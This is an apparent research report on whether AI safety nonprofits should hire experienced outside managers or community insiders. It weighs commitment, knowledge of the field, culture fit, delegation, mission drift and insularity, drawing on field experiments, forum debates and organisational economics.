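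Even if committed people do better work, hiring them for every job may not do the most good. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that hiring an outsider who can do a job equally well frees an insider for a job where commitment matters more. The outsider would probably have done less useful work elsewhere. The commenter also saw an advantage to hiring committed people, who will use the connections and influence they gain from these jobs to help the cause outside working hours. This argument is stronger for an executive director than for a payroll manager.

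### Why would a strong outsider apply?

Another commenter thought the biggest problem with hiring outsiders was adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people an employer least wants. A safety nonprofit pays less than a company, and working there impresses few people's friends and relatives. A manager with an excellent record can get better pay and more prestige elsewhere, so one who applies anyway may have a weakness that other employers have noticed. An insider has a good reason to accept the job anyway, which is commitment to the mission. The most talented applicant by ordinary standards may therefore be an insider.

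Someone replied that most EA organizations pay significantly better than other charities and compete with middling to high salaries in business, though they were less sure about senior jobs. The first commenter agreed that organizations funded by Coefficient Giving paid better than at least 90% of the charity sector, but didn't think this solved the problem, because people work for charities either out of belief in the cause or for the glow of doing good, which ordinary charities provide more of. Few people want a well-paid charity job that their friends don't understand, and even fewer are also highly capable and aware that these jobs exist. The post's writers thought organizations could address this lack of awareness by approaching promising people directly instead of waiting for them to find an advertisement.

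A second reply is that applying is itself evidence of commitment. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) model this by assuming that ability raises what people can earn elsewhere faster than it raises the value of a public service job. More able people therefore give up more by taking the job, so they must care more about the work for applying to make sense. Even if ability and concern for others are unrelated in the population, they are positively correlated among the most able applicants.

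Suppose a nonprofit pays its operations director $180,000. A manager who could earn $190,000 elsewhere gives up little by taking the job, and might apply because the office is near home. A manager who could earn $350,000 gives up $170,000 a year and probably has a serious reason for applying.

An outside manager with an impressive CV may apply out of commitment to the mission, or because a hidden weakness has made it hard to find work elsewhere. Which explanation is more plausible depends on how well the employer can judge ability. If references and work tests show that the candidate is excellent, hidden weakness no longer explains the application, and commitment becomes a likelier reason. If the employer has only a list of impressive past titles, it still has reason to suspect a weakness. The same applies to insiders, some of whom stay in the community because they have found it hard to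 get work outside it.

A director who would get a raise by leaving a mainstream charity for an AI safety organization has an obvious reason to apply, so the employer needn't suspect a hidden weakness. But because the director wouldn't take a pay cut, applying reveals little about their commitment to the mission. As AI safety organizations get more money and raise salaries, applications should become weaker evidence of commitment.

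### Two tests in African health services

Ashraf and colleagues tested their theory when Zambia's government created a new post of community health assistant in 2010. The government wanted two assistants for each of 167 rural communities. Officials worried that offering a civil service career would attract ambitious people who didn't care about their neighbours. The researchers randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group presented the job as a way to advance to positions such as nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other presented it as a way to serve the community.

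Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned of the same career prospects. Later differences between the groups should therefore come from who applied and was hired, not from different incentives on the job.

The researchers interviewed 1,585 applicants. They measured concern for the community by asking whether applicants planned to stay there, and by having them choose among pictures of two circles, "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees.

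| | Career posters | Community posters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants' prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score of those selected | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Prosociality of those selected | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career posters attracted applicants who had better exam results but were less prosocial on average, although the difference in prosociality was not statistically significant. That difference disappeared among the people selected, because local panels gave most weight to ability and the most able applicants in both groups cared equally about the community. If the panels had chosen at random, the recruits from the career districts would have been slightly less prosocial.

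Over 18 months, the assistants recruited with career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children was 25% lower in the areas they served. The assistants were no more likely to quit.

This is good evidence that an employer can advertise for ability without hiring less committed people, provided that it has enough applicants and selects the most able. But it comes from a very different labour market. Most of the applicants were farmers, and all of them wanted to work in the community where they already lived. People who want to improve health in their own village already believe the problem is real, whereas many able managers doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

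An experiment in Uganda had nearly the opposite result. Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited women to give health advice and sell health products in their villages. Some women received leaflets saying that the job paid up to 200,000 shillings a month, about $59 at the time (J-PAL, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*). Other leaflets mentioned up to 30,000 shillings, or at least 7,000.

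The highest pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But it also made women more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of improving health, and it discouraged those who had volunteered in health care. The women it attracted did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the same difference to earning less than expected, so some may have quit out of disappointment rather than lack of commitment.

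The size of the applicant pool may explain part of the contrast. The Zambian panels interviewed almost five people for each post and could pick the most able, while BRAC's recruiters had two or three to choose from. The advertisements also gave different impressions of the work. A nursing career still involves caring for people, but offering a large sum of money for a job that includes selling soap makes it look like a sales job. After the study, BRAC began to stress that the position was voluntary and to play down the earnings.

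*Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations* found in experiments that low pay can help social-mission organizations select people who perform better and cooperate more. But a review by IZA World of Labor concludes from randomized trials in the public sector that better pay and career prospects can attract productive staff without necessarily driving out the motivation to serve.

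A safety nonprofit can compete on salary for an experienced finance director, but its advertisement should probably describe the work first. The nonprofit should also be more cautious about using a high salary to attract people when only two or three candidates are likely to apply.

### What hiring managers want

In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, summarizes conversations with hiring managers at organizations that do technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates could show their independence through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. Few people have five years of direct experience in such a young field, so the managers accepted a strong record on similar projects outside AI safety.

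To judge commitment, they looked for candidates who could explain, from their own perspective, why the work matters, and who ideally had made career choices that reflected this belief. The career choices are better evidence because they involve giving something up. But asking about past choices favours people who discovered the field early, and a manager who only recently heard about AI risk has had no chance to make any. That manager's first such choice may be applying to an organization that has fewer than 50 staff and can't match technology companies' salaries.

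BlueDot has a stake in some of its conclusions. It names lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers see as a strong sign of motivation. Thirty hours is a modest but real demand on a busy executive's time, and more practical than years of volunteering.

The managers' answers support hiring outsiders who can show that they care, and are not a reason to require membership of the effective altruism community. But they may not apply equally to every management job, because the example profiles BlueDot drew from the conversations were of engineers and leaders in research, communications and policy, and none were for operations or finance.

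## Knowledge of the field and fit with its culture

AI safety employers turn down some good managers who worry about AI risk, because these candidates know too little about the field or seem out of place in it. These two objections are separate from doubts about commitment, and either can apply to a candidate without the other.

Context means knowledge of the field. Someone with plenty of it might be able to explain why one nonprofit talks openly about human extinction while another, with the same worries, discusses only cyberattacks when it meets legislators. Culture fit means being at ease with an organization's working norms and manners. The 2026 interview study of hiring for operations and management jobs describes norms that set safety organizations apart even from other EA organizations. Staff explain their reasoning in unusual detail, reject many ordinary conventions and judge activities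 by their cost-effectiveness.

Three hypothetical candidates apply to run a research fellowship. Maria has run training programmes at a hospital for fifteen years. She began to worry about AI last winter and would take a large pay cut to work on it, but she has never heard of "takeoff speed", the field's term for how fast AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it. Daniel has attended AI safety conferences since university and can compare any two organizations' strategies, but he would readily leave for a consulting firm that offered him a better title. Ruth has studied AI risk for a decade and gave up a secure academic job to do so, but she hates attaching probabilities to her guesses and thinks it's rude for junior colleagues to pick apart her drafts in a shared document.

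| | Commitment | Context | Culture fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | High | Low | Unknown |
| Daniel | Low | High | High |
| Ruth | High | High | Low |

An interview about AI risk would probably put Daniel first, since he has the most to say and the easiest manner. But his weakness is the hardest to fix, because reading won't make him care. Maria can read and ask questions, and Ruth's manager could let her collect comments in private. Some norms help people do the work well and aren't just habits, so Ruth's dislike of probabilities may still matter if the job is largely estimating which applicants will do good research.

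### What context consists of

In April 2025 gergo described what experienced applicants tend to lack, after talking to dozens of them at EA conferences. One skilled professional had applied to be chief of staff at Coefficient Giving and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. This person told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after attending an EA conference soon afterwards.

gergo's account of context begins with the landscape: what each organization does, which risks it worries about, and its theory of change, meaning the steps by which it expects its work to reduce those risks. It also includes a record of involvement, such as volunteering or posting on the community's forums. Applicants should recognize some twenty concepts, among them existential risk, expected value and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally). They should know the influential books and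 people, including the field's best-known opponents. They should also understand the culture, which covers the history of AI safety and EA, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its effect on the movement, and the reasons why many people in AI safety now keep their distance from EA.

Some of these items matter much more than others. Somebody who plans a fellowship without knowing which research problems other groups already cover may well duplicate their work, but skipping a particular book wouldn't make the fellowship worse. Having volunteered shows that a person heard about the field early enough and had time to spare, but it isn't knowledge. gergo expects many of the items to become less important as the field grows, and agreed to remove one name after a reader objected that looking it up wouldn't help anyone get a job.

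David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group and has tried to recruit beyond the community, said he cares whether candidates know the concepts, not the words for them. They must know the idea that AI could develop very fast, but needn't know the phrase "takeoff speed". He thinks anyone interested in one of his jobs will probably grasp moral patienthood, whether or not they know the term. He doesn't mind if candidates are unfamiliar with the community's people and events. He added that people enjoy using their group's own terms, even when standard ones exist, because it signals that they belong. By his standard, an interviewer can't tell much from Maria not knowing the phrase "takeoff speed" without also asking her how quickly AI might improve and what would follow.

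Kristoffersson does require candidates to agree with some foundational ideas, including that AI risk is serious and that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. Agreeing with these ideas is different from knowing the field, since a professor could know every argument for an early arrival and reject them all. Kristoffersson warned job seekers that most hiring managers may not share his view.

The questions that gergo attributes to hiring managers mix all these notions. Under the heading of value alignment, the managers ask whether a candidate understands the risks, which is context, and is concerned about catastrophes, which is commitment. They also ask whether the candidate will fit the culture, and how much they will have to argue with the candidate about strategy. A manager who expects a lot of arguing may have found a gap in the candidate's knowledge, or may have met someone who has thought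 about the question and disagrees.

gergo thinks that context matters less for operations, communications, information security and hands-on technical research. It matters more for bringing people into the field, setting strategy, raising money from the field's own donors, and middle and upper management. For senior jobs of that kind, gergo expects employers to prefer a less experienced insider to a professional who might dispute which risks are most important.

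Learning about the field can require already knowing something about it. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist who had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years on moving into the field, felt his lack of context mostly at the start. The career advisers and conferences he hoped to learn from also expected applicants to know a good deal about the field already.

### Why employers want context in advance

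80,000 Hours gives three reasons why a senior hire can't learn the field after starting. The most important is that helping an organization grow takes judgement, because the hire has to make decisions about its priorities and sometimes stand in for its leaders. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years, or that future digital minds will be the main beneficiaries of its work, will spend money differently from an ordinary charity or startup. It may also choose different media partners, approach donors differently and take different risks with its reputation. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on such matters, for example by designing a budget that allows for the early arrival of very powerful AI.

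An office lease shows how context can affect a budget. Suppose a five-year lease costs $100,000 a year, while a flexible one costs $130,000 a year but lets the organization leave after two years. If the organization stays for all five years, the long lease saves $150,000. If it leaves after two, the flexible lease saves $240,000. The flexible lease is cheaper on average when the chance of leaving after two years is above about 38%.

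A finance director who came from a museum might expect five stable years and sign a long lease. The chief executive could prevent this mistake by saying how likely the organization is to move. An employer can pass on this kind of context as a working assumption. It is much harder to pass on the knowledge needed to decide which research agenda deserves a workshop, or which journalist will describe the organization's work fairly. The argument from judgement is therefore much stronger for jobs full of such decisions than for jobs where a few stated assumptions are enough.

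80,000 Hours also argues that culture fit matters, because mission-driven organizations often build trust around shared values, and people are happier and do better work when they believe in the mission. This supports requiring commitment to the mission more than knowledge of the field, since Maria already believes in the mission.

The remaining reason employers prefer people who already know the field is that it has a lot of tacit knowledge, which takes time to absorb, and overstretched staff hesitate to spend time teaching it. The faster new hires can be taught, the weaker this reason is. Some organizations have begun to run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences and give them mentors.

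Some employers also require more context than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, works across many areas and has less of a house view. 80,000 Hours adds that employers usually set a lower bar for well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems.

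### What employers screen for

The 2026 interview study is the most direct evidence on how employers weigh these qualities against each other. Its two interviewers approached about 20 organizations, and twelve responded. When the study came out, seven interviews were complete, two of them with the same person, and at least five were still under way. With one written reply, the findings come from about seven people, including some who lead operations, finance or hiring. Most worked in field-building or governance, and the interviewers acknowledged that they had not yet talked to enough technical organizations.

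The interviewers asked how employers find candidates and judge their fit, what distinguishes hires who do well, and whether the whole field has a shortage. An AI model helped sort the transcripts into themes, and the interviewers then checked everything by hand.

The interviewers were job-seekers themselves and had started out with the idea of a fellowship for people in their position. They list this as a source of bias and treat their results as tentative. Someone who has had trouble getting into the field will readily notice evidence that employers misjudge newcomers. But this bias doesn't easily explain the study's main finding about screening, that employers disagree with one another.

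Some employers look for commitment first because they think a new hire can pick up context on the job, while a lack of commitment is harder to fix. Others look first for professional competence. They think the field's salaries and uncertain careers already put off people who don't care, so screening hard for commitment mostly drives away strong candidates. Maria could get an interview with either kind of employer, but for different reasons. Nobody has tested which approach produces better hires. The employers came closest to agreeing about work tests, which they relied on for operations jobs whatever else they looked for.

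The study also suggests that hiring managers mistake unfamiliarity with the field for low commitment, because most have no established way of telling them apart. The language the field expects people to use to express commitment is changing as AI safety moves away from EA. Employers once took an EA fellowship as some assurance of a candidate's values and basic knowledge, but they now interpret it less consistently. Managers who have spent most of their careers in the field find it hard to interpret a background in consulting, government or industry.

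Nobody knows how often employers mistake committed candidates for uncommitted ones, because nobody has followed the people they turned away. A study could track what candidates rejected as uncommitted did over the following year. If many volunteered for safety groups or took badly paid work in the field, the employers had probably misjudged them.

Knowledge of the field is sometimes a fair sign of a candidate's commitment. A senior professional who has hired for both companies and charities replied to gergo that it seems odd for people to claim a passion for something they haven't read about. That is a reasonable objection to a candidate who claims to have worried about AI for years, but not to one who first heard the arguments last month.

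### Weeks or months

Several people in the interview study thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most operations and management jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects estimated that learning the context takes two to three weeks.

The think-tank manager was disputing a claim by the organizers of the training programme for generalists. They had written that professionals who don't know the field can usually do well in finance, law and human resources, but that people who run programmes or recruit need to understand it well. One of the organizers replied that a programme manager in a small organization makes highly strategic decisions almost every week, and that people without this understanding tend to get them wrong. In the organizer's experience, newcomers start with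 very mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. Getting them to the level core work requires can take months and often fails, so hiring them is expensive and risky.

If a new manager stays for three years, three weeks of learning is 2% of that time and six months is 17%. An employer might accept even six months for somebody much more skilled, especially as people do some useful work while they learn. The chance of outright failure is a bigger deterrent, because the employer would then have to find and teach a replacement.

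The two sides partly have different jobs in mind. The think-tank manager was describing how soon someone can apply existing skills with people and projects to a new subject. Another commenter gave the example of a training course, where the manager handles the schedule, staff, budget and quality, and hires an expert to write the content. The organizer was thinking of a manager who must also decide what the course is for and who should take it. Larger organizations can separate these jobs, and the organizer accepted that many of their management posts need less context, probably including many at Coefficient Giving.

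Grantmaking is at the other extreme, requiring a lot of knowledge of the field. gergo had reassured readers that they could gain context quite fast, but Tom Rowlands, who worked at Coefficient Giving but was speaking for himself, replied that some senior jobs require much more time. Someone from venture capital may be excellent at choosing grants and still need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of competing theories of change and what other funders support.

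Even so, some of the disagreement is about the same job. Two people in the interview study had different views of research managers, who plan projects and support the researchers working on them. One thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, while the other thought such a person would learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

People may also mean different things by a working level of context, such as being able to follow a strategy meeting or to run one when the director is away. A reader of the interview study suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards, and doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring, which probably nobody provides. If that is right, newcomers learn slowly partly because employers don't teach them. The organizer's experience could then be accurate but still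 a poor guide to what a well-taught newcomer would achieve.

Someone who had run a small AI safety group raised two further difficulties. First, people in the field have very different worldviews, and a newcomer who has reduced these to a few bullet points may wrongly believe they understand them. Second, an accountant may need little context to do their job, but an employer who hires one without that context must either limit their chances of promotion or eventually give strategic decisions to someone unprepared for them.

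A fairly simple comparison could settle much of this dispute. Several organizations would track outsiders and insiders they had hired for similar programme jobs. After two weeks, two months and six months, each new hire would work through a new set of real past decisions and explain their choices. They might choose which applicants to admit to a fellowship, or which of two workshops to fund. Experienced people from elsewhere would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If weeks are enough, the outsiders should have nearly caught up with the insiders by the second month. If the organizer is right, many should still be behind, and some should have improved very little after six months.

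The graders might reward answers that sound like their own, so it would be best to use old decisions with known results. An outsider who chooses the applicants who later did well shouldn't lose marks for unfamiliar reasoning. The organizations would also need to run the comparison separately for each closely defined job and record how much mentoring each person received. Until someone does this, an employer could at least count how often a director has to reverse a newcomer's decisions and check whether the number falls.

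### Hiring people who fit in

Employers find culture fit harder to define than knowledge of the field, and they easily confuse it with liking someone. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, examined how elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms chose entry-level professionals. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months helping in one firm's recruiting department. She couldn't sit in on job interviews there, but she talked to interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they chose whom to hire.

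Rivera asked the 120 evaluators to rank what they looked for in job interviews. Fit came first for 30 of the 40 in law, 26 in banking and 16 in consulting, or 60% overall. By fit, they mostly meant shared hobbies, background and manner, which Rivera calls "play styles" as opposed to work styles. About four-fifths of the evaluators used some version of a test in which they imagined being stuck at an airport with the candidate. At the firm where Rivera did her fieldwork, one candidate did well on a business problem and spoke clearly, but wasn't invited back after a manager argued that his taste for avant-garde film and 18th-century literature made him too intellectual.

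The evaluators valued fit because they worked very long hours together and hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer. But the demands of the job don't explain the pattern, because fit counted most in law, where new hires had the least contact with clients and teams, and least in consulting, where they had the most. The consulting firms also made candidates work through a business problem, which gave interviewers something else to judge. Even there, some interviewers passed candidates they liked who had done only a mediocre job on the problem.

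Rivera studied firms that hired young graduates of prestigious universities, after an initial screening had removed many of the differences in ability between them. She didn't measure whether the people who fitted in did better work. A safety nonprofit choosing a finance director is in a different position. Its norms about explaining one's reasoning are work styles, but small organizations whose staff share friends, blogs and sometimes houses also have play styles. An interviewer may feel an immediate rapport with a candidate who knows the same jokes.

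Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who has long taken part in EA discussions, thinks the community's idea of fit hides two biases. He wrote in reply to gergo that many young people assume older colleagues are closed-minded and hard to work with, an attitude he had often met in EA. He also thinks candidates have to signal left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism to seem aligned, although none of these is logically connected to AI safety.

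Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, didn't recognize the first complaint. He had to learn the subject and how people of that age and community communicate, but found this much like any other change of field. People were open to his ideas when he was open to theirs. He agreed that the EA community leans left, but thought this less true of AI safety nonprofits than of other nonprofits. It took him some time to realize that being the only person in the room with different views didn't mean he was unwelcome. He accepted that organizations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders, or fail to integrate experienced professionals.

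These are two men's experiences, and Gruban's move into the field succeeded. He works for Successif, which helps mid-career and senior professionals make that move. gergo's post partly supports Miller on age, saying that hiring managers expect older people's minds to be harder to change on average and that this is probably true. An employer who relies on that average will also reject open-minded older candidates. Discussing a real disagreement with a candidate would show how that person responds to a good argument.

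*The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, by Arthur, Bell and colleagues, examines whether fit predicts anything useful. It combines earlier studies of how well people matched their organizations in values, goals or personality.

| Outcome | Correlations combined | Workers | Corrected correlation with fit | Level that 95% of true correlations should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
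| Job performance | 36 | 5,377 | .15 | −.09 |
| Staying in the job | 8 | 2,476 | .24 | −.06 |
| Attitudes such as job satisfaction | 109 | 108,328 | .31 | .07 |

At a correlation of .15, the better-fitting of two randomly chosen workers would perform better about 55% of the time, compared with 52% for the more experienced of two, though the two figures come from different sets of studies. The link with performance varies a good deal between settings, and in some it may be zero or slightly negative (last column). Fit correlated only .10 with how well people did their assigned tasks, and .22 with behaviour that supports the wider organization. More than half of the link with performance disappeared once the researchers accounted for job satisfaction and similar attitudes.

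Shared values predicted staying better than other kinds of fit did. The correlation was .38, but it is based on only five results covering 942 people. Shared values were no better than other kinds of fit at predicting performance. Values in these studies are closer to mission alignment than to manners, so an employer that wants people to stay has some reason to ask candidates what they care about, but little reason to care whether they share the staff's tastes.

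As in the research on prior experience, all the studies of performance covered only people who already had the job. Arthur and colleagues therefore think their estimates may understate how much fit matters among applicants, but they still advise against using fit in hiring unless an employer has shown that it predicts performance or turnover in its own organization. In the United States, if a test of fit excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, the employer can't legally defend it by showing that the people who pass are more satisfied with their jobs. *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* (Hoffman and Woehr, 2006) likewise found that fit is weakly to moderately related to performance and turnover, and that the strength of the relationship depends on how researchers measure fit.

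The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is also cautious about job-fit measures. According to its *Job-Fit Measures*, research on using them to screen people out is still in its infancy. Employers more often use them early, to let applicants decide whether to continue. A safety organization could do the same by telling Ruth before she applies that colleagues will criticize her drafts in public and ask her for probabilities. She might then ask about these habits or decide not to apply.

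## How shared beliefs affect trust, mission drift and insularity

Employers hire people one at a time, but together those hires determine the mix of beliefs on the staff. One finance director who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe will hardly change a team of ten who are sure it could. If half the team doubts it, the organization will probably spend its money differently. Some people in the field fear this shift, while others worry more about a staff in which nobody has doubts.

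### Two kinds of trust

Employers who say they trust insiders more could mean that they are more confident in insiders' honesty or in their decisions. They may expect insiders to tell the truth, keep promises and not steal, or they may expect them to choose as the employers themselves would.

A chief executive might trust a former bank auditor with the accounts for years but still want to check the auditor's guest list for a conference on AI policy. Shared beliefs don't guarantee financial honesty, either. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, shared many of the EA movement's ideas and gave it a great deal of money, but in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud.

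References and a clean record can show that an outsider is honest, just as they can for an insider. It's harder for an outsider to show that they would make the same decisions as the founders. Someone who has read the same arguments as the founders and reached the same conclusions will probably make similar choices, so membership of the AI safety community is some evidence that a candidate can be trusted to decide as the founders would.

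### Delegating a budget

In *Culture Clash* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen worked out the effects of shared beliefs and values among colleagues. He wanted to predict what happens when two companies merge and the people in each agree among themselves but not with those in the other. A nonprofit of ten insiders that hires ten outsiders in a year is in a similar position.

Van den Steen's theory starts from the fact that honest colleagues can disagree about which plan will work. Each thinks their own view is probably right, so they expect better decisions from people who share it. A simplified example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how this affects delegation.

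Suppose a safety nonprofit has $200,000 to spend on workshops, either for researchers or for policy staff. The director is 80% sure that workshops for researchers are better, and thinks the right choice would do $100,000 more good than the wrong one. The director can either make the decision carefully, which would take time they value at $12,000, or leave it to the head of programmes.

Let *p* be the director's confidence, *s* the probability that the head of programmes would make the same choice, and *V* the value of choosing correctly. If the director decides, the probability of a correct choice is *p*. If the head of programmes decides, it is *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), because the head of programmes can be right either by agreeing with a director who is right or by disagreeing with one who is wrong. The director therefore expects delegation to lose

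(2*p* − 1)(1 − *s*)*V*

| Head of programmes | Probability of the same choice | Expected loss from delegating | Cost of deciding personally | What the director does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.9 | $6,000 | $12,000 | Delegates |
| Outsider | 0.6 | $24,000 | $12,000 | Keeps the decision |

With these numbers, the director delegates to anyone who is more than 80% likely to make the same choice. Shared beliefs also reduce monitoring. The director would want to change the insider's plan one time in ten, compared with four times in ten for the outsider's, so reviewing the insider's plan would usually be a waste of time.

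Colleagues who agree coordinate faster because they can predict each other's decisions. For example, an insider can start inviting speakers before the director has confirmed the topic. The theory also predicts that people who share beliefs are more satisfied, work harder to carry out decisions, communicate more and spend less effort trying to influence one another. These are large advantages for a small organization with overworked leaders.

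But the $24,000 is only the loss the director expects, and the director may be wrong about the workshops. If the director were 50% sure, the formula would give a loss of zero whoever made the decision. The most confident directors therefore have the strongest preference for like-minded managers, whether or not their confidence is justified.

### What people who agree don't find out

*Culture Clash* also predicts that people with shared beliefs will experiment less and collect less information. Suppose the nonprofit could pay $25,000 for a pilot that would show for certain which workshops are better. The director and the head of programmes are both 80% sure that workshops for researchers are better. Without the pilot, they expect to get 80% of the $100,000, or $80,000. The pilot would raise this to $100,000, a gain of $20,000, so it isn't worth the price.

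Now suppose the head of programmes is 80% sure of the opposite, and neither can overrule the other. Without a pilot they would split the budget and get half the value, $50,000. The pilot would gain them another $50,000, so both want it. Each also expects the results to convince the other. Even splitting the budget would teach them something, because they would run both kinds of workshop.

The pair who agreed made a reasonable choice given their beliefs. But they estimated a 20% chance that they were wrong, and they will only ever see the results of one kind of workshop. They may also be too confident. If both got their opinion from the same few blogs, the second person's agreement adds little evidence, though it may feel reassuring.

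The theory doesn't show which staff would do better overall. Disagreement takes time and money, and a founder's belief may be correct. Besley and Persson, in *Organizational Dynamics*, find that a strong culture can help by letting leaders delegate more, but can do harm when it fits the organization's objectives poorly. Some studies of diverse teams find benefits and others find drawbacks. One possible compromise is to hire someone who shares the leader's preference but holds it less strongly. In an economic model of delegation, a leader who favours one option does best with such a person, who has more reason to investigate before deciding.

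Leaders may also overestimate how much their staff agree. People can't observe each other's beliefs, so they infer them from behaviour. *Birds of a Feather* (Li and Van den Steen, 2020) shows that people may therefore enforce norms they privately reject, because they want colleagues to think they share the group's beliefs. For example, a researcher who privately thinks powerful AI is decades away might criticize a colleague for proposing a ten-year project. Everyone in the meeting then becomes a little more certain that nobody else has doubts. This is one way a group can develop groupthink, where members suppress their doubts and mistake each other's silence for agreement.

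### The mission-drift argument

One commenter on the EA Forum post about hiring outsiders thought it had missed the main disadvantage, mission drift, in which an organization gradually moves away from its original goal. In the commenter's view, people with different values subtly push an organization towards the mainstream, and the effect would appear only over a long time.

The argument that hiring outside managers causes mission drift depends on four premises: outsiders hold more mainstream views than the founders; these views affect their decisions at work; the decisions lean in the same direction and nobody reverses them; and together, the decisions change the organization's purpose.

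The average outsider probably holds mainstream views on AI, but someone who takes a pay cut to work on AI safety is probably more worried than most. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article on the field's isolation, cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk was at the bottom of the public's list of concerns about AI in every demographic group. People who rank unemployment above extinction may still be worried about both.

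These views, like knowledge of the field, matter most in jobs that call for judgement about AI. A head of communications who finds talk of extinction embarrassing might keep cutting it from press releases. The commenter worried less about accountants than about employees who later apply for jobs with more influence.

Small decisions add up to mission drift only if they push in the same direction, since random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose ten of a new manager's 100 decisions each year depend on views about AI, and the manager makes five of those differently from how the founders would have. If colleagues notice and reverse four, only one remains. With ten such managers and founders who have stopped checking, 50 remain each year. One outsider among insiders is therefore a small risk, much smaller than a leadership team of outsiders that chooses its own successors.

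The commenter gave no example of a safety organization that had drifted in this way. Someone could look for one by comparing an organization's grants, publications and job advertisements over ten years and recording who made each decision. There is better evidence from other sectors, such as microfinance banks that mixed two kinds of staff.

Insiders can also move an organization away from its goal. Shared concern at the start doesn't protect it from competition, investors or its founders' ambitions. OpenAI was founded partly because of worries about superintelligence, and it became one of the leading companies building advanced AI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared this to people worried about the climate founding the biggest oil companies.

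### Drift or correction

Another commenter replied that the EA movement is fallible and that people who disagree with it often have good reasons. If so, some drift towards the mainstream would be an improvement. The commenter who feared drift answered that anyone who doesn't think especially highly of EA should support a group they admire more.

This answer works for goals but not for beliefs about facts. Donors who gave to prevent human extinction didn't agree to fund a campaign against deepfakes, even a good one. But if the staff believe that private briefings are the best way to influence legislators, and the legislators actually respond to voters, a colleague who changes the staff's minds is helping them reach their own goal.

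The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed in this second way. Transformer reports that its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recently turned to public outreach after decades of treating it as a distraction. Soares toured to promote their book and spoke at a protest in San Francisco, and in February 2026 the two met Senator Bernie Sanders. They chose these more conventional methods themselves, without making their goal more conventional.

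It can be hard to tell in advance whether changing methods will also change the goal. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement for AI safety would take up causes such as child safety and limits on data centres, and eventually drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Congress will pass AI laws in any case, and will leave out the concerns of people who avoid politics. If a safety group hired a trade union organizer to run its campaigns, Leicht might see the start of mission drift, while McCoy might think the group should have made the change long ago.

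### When colleagues leave

People argued publicly about the choice between trust and a range of views in 2025, when three employees of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends and forecasts AI progress, left to found Mechanize. Mechanize makes training data and simulated workplaces meant to help AI automate the whole economy. Epoch had received $9 million from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to one forum user, and many people who wanted AI to develop more slowly were angry.

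One EA Forum contributor concluded that employers should think about what people might do after they leave, because a job gives them knowledge, contacts and status. An employer should therefore ask whether it wants to empower the person it is hiring. The contributor was willing to empower diligent, honest and wise people with very different views, but thought value alignment mattered for everyone else.

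A critic asked how an organization could forecast AI well if it hired only people committed to the view that powerful AI would arrive soon. One of the founders of Mechanize thought powerful AI was 30 to 40 years away. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, also thinks a range of views is important for working out what will happen. Forecasters who share an assumption have little reason to test it, so the drawbacks that *Culture Clash* predicts directly affect Epoch's forecasts.

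The contributor proposed hiring people who disagree about forecasts but agree on conduct, such as not using what they learn at Epoch to speed up AI. The critic thought a norm strong enough to work would also put off anyone who didn't share the usual beliefs. That is partly true, because someone who thinks faster progress would save lives has little reason to accept the norm. But another participant pointed out that people can expect powerful AI to take decades and still oppose speeding it up.

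This case is weak evidence about hiring outside managers, partly because a founder who has a change of mind can shift an organization much further than a new operations manager can. The three founders were researchers who, according to an investor in Mechanize, had engaged with arguments about AI risk more than most people, so screening for familiarity with those arguments would not have excluded them. Some forum users also doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organization or that its staff had broken any promise. Sevilla said that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

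### The insularity argument

Other critics think the community's main problem is insularity, the tendency to hear mostly from its own members. Carla Zoe Cremer argued this in 2020 after about five years' experience of the EA movement. In Cremer's view, people are so uncertain about how to do the most good that they will inevitably make mistakes, and the movement depends on members who notice them. But people who want the most impact from each dollar also want to avoid long debates about goals and methods, so they prefer colleagues who already agree with them and probably share their blind spots.

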